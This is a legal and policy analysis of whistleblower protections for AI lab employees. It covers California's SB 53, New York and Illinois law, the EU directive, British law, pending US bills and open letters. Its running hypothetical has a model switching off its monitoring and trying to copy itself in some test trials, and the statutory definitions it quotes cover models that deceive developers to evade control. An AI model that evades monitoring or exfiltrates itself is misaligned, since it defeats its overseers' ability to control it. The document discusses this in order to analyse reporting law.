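California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It was the first state law on frontier AI to take effect, and the others mostly follow it. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, lists two overlapping sets of duties: labs must publish and follow safety rules, and they must not punish or gag certain employees.

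The act applies to a "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that in late January 2026 the only publicly known frontier developers were OpenAI and xAI, and that only OpenAI counted as large. By July, METR (2026) also listed Google and Anthropic among the companies that SB 53 and similar laws govern. Labs don't always publish how much computing they use, so an employee whose team doesn't see those figures might not know whether the act applies to her employer.

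#### Who counts as a covered employee

SB 53's new protection for reporting danger, as opposed to lawbreaking, applies only to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a lab loses control of a model or someone steals one. They can also include a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, unless it does so in a test designed to bring out that behaviour. The researcher's 12 trials are therefore not incidents, but she is probably covered because her job is to look for the risk of such incidents.

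An engineer on the next team who saw the same logs might not be covered. LawAI thinks a court could read the definition to cover everyone who works on information security, or only part of the safety team.

The California law does not cover contractors. An earlier version of the bill did, but a California Legislature analysis lists their removal among the amendments, along with a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late changes that narrowed who qualifies. The criticism seems right to me when it comes to testing, because labs often hire outsiders to attack their models and look for failures, so the amendment excluded some of the people most likely to find one.

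#### How bad the danger has to be

A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" resulting from a catastrophic risk. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

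Escape is on the list, so the researcher's worry is of a kind the act covers, but she also has to connect it to 51 casualties or a billion dollars in damage. Suppose she puts the chance of an escape after release at 3%, and the chance that an escaped model does that much harm at 5%. The combined risk is 0.03 × 0.05 = 0.15%, or about 1 in 670. It is unclear whether that is "material", because the act sets a threshold for the harm but none for the probability. An airline would ground a plane at those odds, but a judge might consider the figure too speculative because it is the product of two guesses.

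LawAI expects this uncertainty to discourage people from reporting. It also objects that the act does not cover a model that kills hundreds of people in separate incidents, or a human-directed cyberattack of any size. New York, by comparison, protects reports of significant harm to even one person.

#### Whom she may tell

A covered employee may tell the Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list doesn't include the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the labs' own incident reports. It also doesn't include journalists or the public, even in an emergency.

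SB 53 may not protect disclosures to legislators. The act doesn't define "federal authority", which LawAI thinks may not include members of Congress, and it doesn't mention state legislators. But the Attorney General can choose to pass a covered employee's report to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, after strongly considering any risk to trade secrets and security. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, so voters are unlikely to see them.

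Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company, which employees can use if they act in good faith. The company must send the employee monthly updates on its investigation and share the reports and its responses every quarter with its officers and directors, except any whom the report accuses. This improves on a channel that ends with one manager, but LawAI found two weaknesses. The act doesn't expressly forbid a company to try to identify who made a report, which may be easy if only a small team can use the channel. The ban on retaliation also protects only employees who have reasonable cause for their concern, so an employee with an honest but poorly supported worry could use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under the act if the company punishes her.

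#### What she can win

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her disclosure probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if she had kept quiet. This partly offsets the company's advantage in holding the personnel records, because it loses if it can't produce good ones. A judge can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues when deciding. If she wins, the court can make the company pay her lawyers.

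LawAI puts the official fine at up to $10,000 per violation, which is at most 0.002% of a large developer's annual revenue, so the lawsuit is the main deterrent. SB 53 also forbids labs to make contracts that prevent covered employees from making these disclosures, so, like Rule 21F-17, it applies to silencing agreements as well as dismissals.

#### Everyone else in California

Employees who aren't covered can still rely on section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, California's general whistleblower law. It protects reports of a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a manager. According to a summary by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it also protects testimony before a public body holding a hearing or inquiry. It doesn't protect reports of conduct that is dangerous but legal.

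SB 53 made this older law much more useful by giving labs new legal duties. A large developer now breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. Any employee may therefore report a skipped safety test as lawbreaking if the framework promised that test. This could matter more than the protection for covered employees, since a skipped test is much easier to prove than a catastrophic risk.

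CEB's *Where Whistleblower Protections Fit* (2026), a guide for California lawyers, gives an example similar to the one here, in which a developer notices a system bypassing its safety protocols, reports it internally and is protected from retaliation. That is right only if either the developer is a covered employee and the danger is catastrophic, or the lab has broken a rule.

### New York and the newer state laws

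Section 740 of New York's Labor Law is older than any AI statute and suits the researcher better than SB 53 does. Since 2022 it has covered former employees and individual contractors as well as current employees, in every industry. The employee must reasonably believe that her employer's activity breaks a law or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, with no minimum number of casualties.

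An employee may tell a supervisor or a "public body". The section defines public bodies to include courts, regulators, Congress and state legislatures, as well as individual legislators and their staff. Before going to a public body, she must make a good-faith effort to notify her employer, unless she reasonably believes that the danger is imminent and serious, that her supervisor would destroy evidence, or that the supervisor already knows and won't act. If the company retaliates, she can ask a jury for her job back, lost pay and other compensation, with punitive damages in the worst cases. The section doesn't protect disclosures to journalists.

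The enacted text of New York's AI law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has sections on transparency, reporting and violations but none on whistleblowers. The bill had its own whistleblower protections when it was first introduced, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that an amendment removed them. New Yorkers don't get SB 53's anonymous channel, although METR's comparison table describes the act's obligations as the same as California's. Once RAISE takes effect on 1 January 2027, however, section 740 will let people report violations of it.

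Connecticut followed California more closely. Its whistleblower rules for frontier developers took effect on 1 October 2026, with the same computing and revenue thresholds, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-15* (2026) also defines a covered employee in nearly the same way. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), developers may not make or enforce any policy or contract that allows them to punish a covered employee with reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger.

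On paper, Illinois has gone furthest. WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reported that Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Covered employees will be able to report dangers to much the same people as in California, plus the state's emergency management agency. METR noted that an amendment to the state's general whistleblower law bans retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of the AI act and doesn't name a recipient, so it may protect an employee who tells a newspaper. That would be a first among the state AI laws, but it wouldn't help our researcher, who has no violation to disclose.

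### The European Union

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers, job applicants and former workers, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation for the disclosure. But it only covers reports of breaches of EU law in listed fields, so reporting a danger alone isn't enough.

Since 2 August 2026 those fields have included AI. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons*, applies the directive to infringements of the act. Member states have to put directives into their own law, and some may be late doing so, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a guide to the act. METR says the protection covers employees whose contracts are under EU law, so a researcher in San Francisco can't rely on it just because her lab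 sells its models in the EU.

The person reporting needs reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and concerns a breach. The directive counts an act as a breach if it is unlawful or defeats the purpose of the rules, and it also covers reasonable suspicions about breaches that are very likely to happen. The researcher could therefore argue that releasing this model in six weeks would breach the AI Act's requirement that makers of the most powerful general-purpose models assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control.

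If the lab planned to keep the model for its own use, she would have a much weaker case. The act's definition of a general-purpose model, which METR quotes, leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) separately excludes models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. European protection is weakest for models that labs use internally and never sell, which may include some of the most worrying ones.

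A whistleblower may report to her company or go straight to an authority, most obviously the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes the office's online form, which is open to anyone with a professional connection to a model provider. People can write in any EU language, attach documents, and answer questions through a secure inbox while staying anonymous. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and reports on follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The tool opened before the EU Whistleblower Directive's protection applied to AI Act reports, so its early users had to rely mainly on confidentiality.

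The directive also protects some disclosures to the public, which no American law in force clearly does for a lab employee. An employee qualifies if she first reports to an authority and no appropriate action follows within those three or six months. She also qualifies if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because it risks irreversible damage. She may also go public if she reasonably expects that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or if the breach is unlikely to be dealt with, perhaps because someone would destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company. The directive's preamble mentions social media, the press and elected officials together as ways of making information public, so disclosures to a legislator generally get no special treatment.

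An AI escaping human control would be a clear example of irreversible damage, and with six weeks to go, the whistleblower can't wait three months for a reply. She would still have to show a breach. If she can, the company has to prove that it punished her for some other reason. She also isn't liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement if she reasonably believed the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and she can't sign these rights away.

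### Britain

British law matters here because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers, including many contractors and agency staff, who reasonably believe that their disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. One is that somebody's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". The danger doesn't have to be illegal, so the researcher qualifies more easily than in most of the United States.

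The word "likely" could be a problem for the researcher. In *Kraus v Penna* (2004), a case about a likely breach of a legal duty, an appeal tribunal took it to mean more probable than not, and she doesn't think an escape is that probable. She can answer that the act covers cases where people are likely to be in danger, even if they are not likely to be hurt, and that a 3% chance of a disaster already puts them in danger. This seems the better reading, but an employer would contest it.

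The tests get stricter as the audience gets wider. To tell her employer, she needs only the reasonable belief already described. She may also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator or other person on an official list, if she reasonably believes the matter is within their remit and what she says is substantially true. The list includes the Health and Safety Executive for dangers to the public from people's work, which could plausibly include building AI. It also includes members of the House of Commons, for any matter the list covers.

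A whistleblower who goes to the press is protected only if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain, and is acting reasonably in all the circumstances. She must also meet one of three further conditions. Either she has already told her employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing, or she reasonably expects to be punished for telling them, or no prescribed person covers the matter and she reasonably fears that her employer would conceal or destroy the evidence. To decide whether going to the press was reasonable, a tribunal considers whom she told, how serious the matter is, and what the employer or regulator did about any earlier report.

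A separate route for "exceptionally serious" matters does not impose that further condition. Losing control of a powerful model would surely count as exceptionally serious, but she would still have to show that her choice of recipient was reasonable. Telling a specialist reporter, who can check the material and leave out the dangerous parts, is easier to defend than posting it publicly, where people who want to copy the model could read it.

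A worker who loses her job over a protected disclosure can claim unfair dismissal from her first day at work, with no cap on compensation. If she applies within seven days, a tribunal can order the company to keep paying her until the full hearing. Any contract term that would bar her from making a protected disclosure is void.

### One warning, five listeners

The table shows how each law would treat the researcher's warning if she works where the law applies and a court finds her belief reasonable. A "Yes" in the American rows also depends on the court finding the danger specific and serious enough.

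| Law | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Journalist | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank | No | No | No | No | No |
| Whistleblower Protection Act | No | No | No | No | No |
| Federal contractor law, if her lab has a contract | Perhaps | Perhaps | Perhaps, in Congress | No | No |
| SB 53, covered employee | Yes | Yes, the Attorney General or a federal authority | Doubtful | No | No |
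| California, other employees | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York, section 740 | Yes | Yes, usually after telling her employer | Yes, on the same terms | No | No |
| EU directive | If she can show a likely breach | If she can show a likely breach | Only if she also meets the conditions for going public | Same as for a legislator | Same as for a legislator |
| Britain | Yes | Probably | Probably, an MP | Possibly | Unlikely |

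In the United States, her protection does not extend to disclosures to a journalist, and in California it probably does not extend to disclosures to a legislator either. Yet a warning is most likely to reach a political agenda through the recipients in the last three columns.

A small change in the facts would alter several rows. If the lab's published framework had promised not to release a model that can switch off its monitoring, she could tell the Attorney General that the lab had broken its promise, even if she were not a covered employee. In Illinois, from January, she might even be able to tell a reporter. American law favors insiders who can identify a broken rule within a broader concern. This is good discipline in some ways, but it leaves her with little protection when her concern is that the rules are too weak.

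She could also be sued, because a ban on retaliation doesn't necessarily stop a company from claiming that she gave away its trade secrets. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If she doesn't suspect a violation, the immunity may not cover her even when she talks to a regulator.

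### Use and enforcement so far

The new laws have almost no track record. California's Attorney General must publish anonymised yearly figures on covered employees' reports starting in 2027, so nobody outside the government yet knows how many people have used SB 53 or whether officials acted on their reports. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still treats the act as only beginning to be implemented. LawAI worries that the Attorney General may be unable to act on a report of a danger that breaks no law, since the office has no clear mandate to intervene.

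The state laws also face federal opposition. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to block states from regulating AI, and Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) predicted that California would challenge it. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, but federal law can override SB 53, so Congress could remove these protections as well as add to them.

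OpenAI's dismissals show how awkward a first case under SB 53 might be. The executive it fired in January 2026 had objected to erotica and raised concerns about children's safety. Neither is a catastrophic risk under the act, so she would need to have reported a violation of some law. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three researchers fired in October say the company punished them for being outspoken about safety, which OpenAI disputes. They worked on safety, so they may well have been covered employees if California law governed their contracts. But SB 53 wouldn't protect what they told METR and other outside safety groups, which aren't among the act's permitted recipients. A claim would depend on what they had told their managers and executives, and on whether it concerned a catastrophic risk or a breach of the act. If they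 could show that those conversations contributed to the firings, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

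## The US bills written for AI whistleblowers

Federal law gives little protection to a lab employee who reports a danger that breaks no rule. Members of Congress have drafted three proposals that would help such employees. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (S.1792) in May 2025. Two proposals from June 2026 reuse much of its wording: an amendment to the annual defence bill and part of the Great American AI Act, a broad House draft. None of the three appears to have become law by early December 2026.

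### From a complaint to a bill

Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to Sam Altman in August 2024, after whistleblowers complained to the SEC about OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. He introduced S.1792 nine months later. His office's announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, cites the letter as background, so the path from the disclosures to the bill is unusually easy to follow.

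It is harder to say how much the disclosures changed. Grassley has backed whistleblower laws for decades, and he said in *Grassley Discusses AI Whistleblower Protection Act During A Starting Point Interview*, published by his office, that most of the whistleblowers he deals with work in government. He also had older statutes to copy from. The 2024 disclosures gave him an industry to apply his interest to and evidence that its staff needed help, but they probably didn't create that interest.

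Three Republicans and three Democrats first sponsored the bill, and a fourth Democrat, Elissa Slotkin, joined later, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. *Senator Grassley Introduces Bill to Protect AI Whistleblowers* (Lee, 2025) reported that the National Whistleblower Center endorsed the bill the day it was introduced. The president of Americans for Responsible Innovation argued in a release from the lead Democratic sponsor (Office of Sen. Chris Coons, 2025) that employees know firsthand of practices that may endanger the public and national security.

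In June 2025, twenty-two groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the committee in charge of S.1792, to support the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Senator Chuck Grassley's office. They included the National Employment Law Project, the National Decency Coalition and the Secure AI Project, which otherwise have little in common. Nobody prominent seems to have campaigned against the bill, and the public disputes have been over the House draft.

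### What S.1792 would protect

Under the U.S. Senate bill, employees could report two kinds of problems. An "AI security vulnerability" is a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI, by theft or other means. An "AI violation" is either a breach of federal law related to AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security.

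A whistleblower needs only a reasonable belief that she is reporting one of these. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the test as good faith, but the bill's text is stricter because an honest belief can still be unreasonable.

Under the wording about danger, the employee reports the company's failure to respond to a danger, not the danger itself. The safety researcher's model switched off its monitoring and tried to copy itself in 12 of 400 trials. When she first tells her manager, the company can hardly have failed to respond to something it didn't know about. A court might well protect her anyway, given the law's purpose. She could also report the result as a security vulnerability, because if the model can copy itself to an outside machine, whoever controls that machine might acquire it. If her manager listens but keeps the release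 date, she has a much clearer violation to report.

S.1792 covers current and former employees and independent contractors. It has no threshold for computing power or revenue. Unlike California's SB 53, it also has no 51-casualty threshold and doesn't require whistleblowers to work on the safety team. It would protect reports to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member or committee of Congress, a supervisor, or a colleague with authority to investigate, as well as testimony in an official investigation. It wouldn't protect disclosures to journalists or the public, such as a resignation post on X.

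### Complaints, deadlines and remedies

Under S.1792, an employee who suffers retaliation would first file a complaint with the Labor Department, following the procedure Congress wrote for airline whistleblowers. The bill sets no deadline for that complaint, but the airline law allows 90 days. The burden of proof would shift to her employer much as it does under SB 53.

If the department hasn't reached a final decision after 180 days, and the delay isn't due to her bad faith, she can sue in federal court and ask for a jury. The bill bars lawsuits brought more than six years after the retaliation, or more than three years after she knew or should have known the key facts, with an outer limit of ten years. These limits probably won't help someone who misses the 90-day deadline, because she can go to court only after filing with the department.

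A whistleblower who wins her case under S.1792 gets her job back with the same seniority, double back pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The Labor Department or the court can add any other appropriate remedy. Unlike the SEC's programme, the bill pays no reward.

An employee cannot waive these rights by contract. The bill also overrides agreements that would force her into arbitration first. A private arbitrator decides such disputes, usually in confidence, so other employees and the public may never hear of them.

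### The two later versions

Grassley and Coons offered their amendment to the defence bill in June 2026. Sayidali and colleagues describe its protections as nearly identical to those in S.1792. They say it extends protection to contractors, though S.1792 already covered them. Its main advantage over S.1792 is that Congress passes a defence bill every year.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as a discussion draft the same month. Section 113 copies S.1792's procedure, remedies and ban on waivers almost word for word, but it changes what people can report. It defines an AI violation only as a breach of federal law and drops the category of security vulnerabilities.

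Section 113 may protect reports of dangers that break no law, but only through a cross-reference. It protects "any other lawful disclosure" under two paragraphs of the law for federal employees, one of which covers substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. A lab could argue that private staff can't make a disclosure under a paragraph about federal staff. A court would probably reject this argument because it would leave the cross-reference with almost no effect. But the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes section 113 as protecting reports of violations of federal AI law and doesn't mention dangers, which would help the lab. The drafters could remove the doubt by copying one clause from S.1792.

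The draft would partly make up for this by adding federal requirements that developers could violate. A large developer that skipped a safety test promised in its published framework would be breaking the law, as under SB 53. McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft's requirements won't apply to most companies that merely use AI. Section 113 looks like an exception, because it covers any employer in commerce and any breach of federal law related to operating AI.

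### Where the proposals stand

| Proposal | Protects reports of a danger that breaks no law? | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| S.1792 | Yes | In a Senate committee since May 2025, with no further action by June 2026 |
| Defence-bill amendment | Yes | Offered in June 2026; the full Senate had not passed the defence bill by mid-October |
| Great American AI Act, section 113 | Probably | Discussion draft; the sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July 2026 |

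In June 2026, Legisletter's *S. 1792* (2026), another tracker, listed no action on the bill after its referral to committee on the day Grassley introduced it. The bill had by then spent a year on the third rung of the ladder from mention to enforcement.

The Senate can move much faster than it has on S.1792. On 21 May 2026, it passed a different whistleblower bill, for employees of government contractors, by unanimous consent (Congressional Record, 2026). That procedure takes minutes, but a single senator can block it. S.1792 hasn't passed this way, which suggests that a senator would object or that its sponsors haven't tried.

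The amendment is competing with many others. On 23 June alone, senators filed more than a hundred amendments to the defence bill, on subjects from quantum sensors to a medal for a Vietnam veteran. The Congressional Record marks each as "ordered to lie on the table", meaning it awaits consideration and may never receive it. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) noted in October that the full House had passed its version of the bill, while only a committee had approved the Senate's. Even if the Senate adopts the amendment, it has to survive negotiations with the House.

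The Great American AI Act met resistance. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of strict requirements on companies, while Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) cited a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about AI's dangers. ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework* reported that many observers doubted the bill would get out of committee.

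In July its sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. Their summary, as reported in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), lists audits, incident reporting and risk assessments, but not whistleblower protection. If the full text matches the summary, the sponsors dropped section 113. House leaders were giving AI bills little floor time in any case. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor.

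### Three gaps

Sayidali and colleagues support all three proposals but argue that each leaves out some of the ways in which labs keep people quiet.

Sayidali and colleagues object first that the bills help only after someone has spoken. S.1792 forbids punishment "because of any lawful act done" by the employee, so it doesn't cover a gag clause she signs on her first day, which isn't a punishment for anything. The ban on waivers would make the clause unenforceable against a protected report, but the company would face no penalty for writing it, and nobody would have to tell her it was void. An employee still deciding whether to call a regulator would be nearly as frightened as before. Sayidali and colleagues want AI law to follow the SEC's Rule 21F-17 and penalise the agreement itself.

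They also object that the bills leave out unpaid outside testers. S.1792 defines an employer as someone who pays a covered person "any compensation" for work, so an academic who tests a model without pay has no claim if the lab closes her account after an embarrassing finding. Someone who gets a small bounty for finding a flaw might qualify as a contractor. Staff at an outside testing organisation would have protection against their own employer, but not against a lab that cuts off their access. Labs need to be able to remove people who break their terms of service, so a good rule would have to separate real abuse from inconvenient results, which is harder than adding testers to the list of people covered.

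The bill doesn't name outside testers as recipients of disclosures either. This matters for the researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026, since part of the dispute is about what one of them told METR. He could argue that METR was "working for the employer" with authority to investigate, because OpenAI had brought it in. But METR's independence, the reason for hiring it, would weaken that argument.

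The last gap is equity, which S.1792 doesn't mention. Its ban on discriminating "in any other manner" in the terms of employment or post-employment is broad enough that a court could apply it to cancelled shares, but the amount a whistleblower would recover is less certain. Suppose the researcher in the earlier example loses her job and wins her case two years later, having earned nothing in between. She has lost $700,000 in salary, which the bill doubles to $1.4 million, and $1 million in equity that would have vested. If the court treats the equity as back pay, it doubles too and she receives $3.4 million. If the court treats it as an ordinary loss, she receives $2.4 million. If the court finds the value of private shares too speculative, she receives only the $1.4 million.

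Sayidali and colleagues would add one sentence that explicitly defines equity clawbacks as retaliation. That would help, but the sentence should also cover exclusion from share sales, which accounted for about half of the expected loss in the earlier example. It also wouldn't have protected Daniel Kokotajlo, whose case they use to illustrate the problem. He hadn't reported anything to an official. He had refused to sign away his right to criticize the company publicly, and because none of these bills protects public criticism, his case is an argument for banning non-disparagement agreements instead.

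### The case against broad protection

An employee who reports a danger may have to reveal some of a lab's valuable secrets. S.1792 limits this risk mainly by protecting only disclosures to listed recipients within the company or the government. It also protects only "lawful" acts, so it wouldn't excuse an employee who gave classified material to someone without clearance. But the list includes every member of Congress, and the bill doesn't require any of them to keep what they hear confidential. A company could reasonably ask for a secure reporting channel or a requirement that recipients protect trade secrets.

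Leaks about security raise a similar worry, since a precise description of a weakness is also useful to a thief. S.1792 treats bad security as something insiders should report. The case for protecting disclosure is stronger here, because a lab that punishes employees for pointing out flaws is likely to leave more of them unfixed, and employees can usually describe a flaw to an official without publishing it.

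Differences of opinion are a harder problem, because two competent people can see the same 12 failures in 400 trials and disagree about whether extra monitoring is an "appropriate" response or the lab should delay the release. A court could call this a policy dispute, as the Federal Circuit did in Vaughn Standley's satellite case. Companies might also fear that a poor performer will file a safety report to become hard to fire, since the company would then have to justify a dismissal by clear and convincing evidence.

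The requirements of a reasonable belief and a substantial and specific danger are meant to filter out such reports. Sayidali and colleagues add that federal whistleblower law has used the danger standard for decades. That is reassuring about "substantial and specific", but much less so about "appropriately", which S.1792 leaves undefined. Judges would have to decide how much caution a frontier lab owes the public, and both sides would find the early cases hard to predict.

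### Why a coalition refused to trade

Some in Congress want federal law to override state AI laws, which is known as preemption. Whistleblower protection is popular with both parties, so it would be an obvious concession to offer in exchange for preemption. In December 2025 the National Whistleblower Center, nine other organisations and seven individuals, including Kokotajlo, rejected such a deal in advance. In their letter to congressional leaders, Transparency International U.S.'s *Opposition to Federal Preemption of State AI Laws* (2025), they strongly supported S.1792 but insisted that its protections must "never be traded for preemption".

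The signatories reasoned that a right to report violations does little if there are no rules to violate. If a state requires a safety test and Congress cancels the requirement, an employee who reports a skipped test is no longer reporting anything unlawful. Federal preemption would also weaken the general state laws that protect people who report violations, and it could remove SB 53's protection for employees who report catastrophic risks when no law has been broken.

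The Great American AI Act, released six months later, combines whistleblower protections with preemption of state law. It would block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models for three years. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, presents this as raising the best state rules, including SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, to a national standard that state attorneys general could help enforce. This is better than the coalition feared, because the draft replaces the state rules with federal ones. It would also cover contractors and employees in states with no AI law. The preemption would expire after three years, but the whistleblower protections in section 113 have no end date.

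Employees would still lose SB 53's anonymous internal channel, which has no equivalent in Section 113. Section 113's protection for reporting dangers that break no law depends on that awkward cross-reference. In Illinois, employees could also lose whatever protection state law gives people who tell a newspaper about violations of the new AI act.

The coalition's refusal makes most sense if S.1792 can pass alone, and the bill's year without movement is a reason to doubt that. But a preemption bill may also be a poor way to pass whistleblower protections. The letter cites the Senate's 99–1 vote to strike an earlier moratorium on state AI laws, so protections tied to a similar measure could easily fail with it.

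## Open letters and joint statements

Neither current American law nor the bills before Congress would protect a lab employee who criticises her employer in public. Insiders can partly make up for this by speaking in large groups. Four joint statements on the dangers of AI are especially well known, and they differ widely in who signed them and what they asked for.

### Why people sign together

The researcher in the earlier worked example put the chance of retaliation at 40% and her expected loss at about $405,000. Suppose she signs a letter with 329 colleagues, and her lab, if it retaliates, can punish only five people. If it chooses them at random, her chance of punishment falls to 0.4 × 5/330, or 0.6%, and her expected loss to about $6,000. A real lab would probably target the organisers, so the people who draft a letter and collect the names get much less protection than the last person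 to sign it.

Short texts attract more signers because each extra claim gives someone a reason to refuse. If a letter makes ten claims and 90% of potential signers accept each one, only about 35% (0.9¹⁰) can honestly sign it, assuming their views on the claims are independent. Views usually cluster, so the real loss is smaller, but it still pushes organisers towards a single sentence.

Well-known or unlikely signers give reporters a story. The signers of an October 2025 statement included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, Steve Bannon and an adviser to the Pope. Prince Harry's signature probably brought the statement to people who don't read about AI, but it isn't evidence that superintelligence is dangerous. Joint signatures from rivals are more informative. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan (2026; *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI,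 and Meta*) that agreement among companies with so many bitter disagreements was a warning worth heeding.

### Four statements and what they asked for

| Statement | Wording | Signers | Demand | Official response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Several hundred words, on dangers from propaganda to loss of control | Over 1,000 at launch, later more than 30,000; academics, executives and the public | That all labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | Members of the European Parliament backed its core message; no government imposed a pause |
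| Extinction statement, May 2023 | One sentence of 22 words | Over 350 at launch; researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | None, beyond treating the risk as a global priority | The British prime minister and the president of the European Commission quoted it |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | One sentence with two conditions | Over 700 at launch, later more than 100,000; scientists, politicians, faith leaders, celebrities and the public | A ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it is safe and the public strongly supports it | A US Senate bill made a similar demand 11 months later, with no known link |
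| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | About 150 words | 1,134 on the first day, at least 1,324 in the end; employees of AI companies | That the US government support international work on tools for slowing AI development | Members of Congress cited it in support of other measures |

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, organised the pause letter and the superintelligence statement. The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, organised the extinction statement. This was a single sentence, which said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. It did not say how AI might cause extinction, how likely this was or what anyone should do about it.

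The pause letter made the most exacting demand of 2023, yet it drew far more signers than the extinction statement. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who would have had to carry out the pause, didn't sign it, but all three signed the extinction statement two months later. None of them signed the 2025 call for a ban, while Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist did sign the mild request of 2026. A concrete demand therefore seems to deter mainly the people who would have to comply with it. Four cases can't prove this, especially as the organisers were looking for different signers each time.

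Signatories from AI labs are valuable to a legislator because they speak against their apparent interest when they admit a danger. But the legislator also needs a proposal to act on. The open letter calling for a six-month pause made a clear one, and everyone could see that it had failed when no lab paused. People behind the letter repeated their call that autumn in The Hill's *Six months later, our call to slow AI development is more crucial*. Nobody could tell whether a government had complied with the extinction statement, since almost any policy on AI counts as giving the risk some priority.

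Signing a letter is also easy and commits the signer to little. Elon Musk signed the pause letter the same month he incorporated his own AI company, xAI. Some early signatures were fake, including Sam Altman's, and the organisers had to tighten their checks. The number of signers is therefore weaker evidence than the identities of a few dozen of them.

### Hinton leaves Google

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, hadn't signed the pause letter. He had worked at Google for a decade and told the *New York Times* that he didn't want to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had left. The newspaper reported his departure on 1 May 2023. He said he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google, and added that Google had acted very responsibly.

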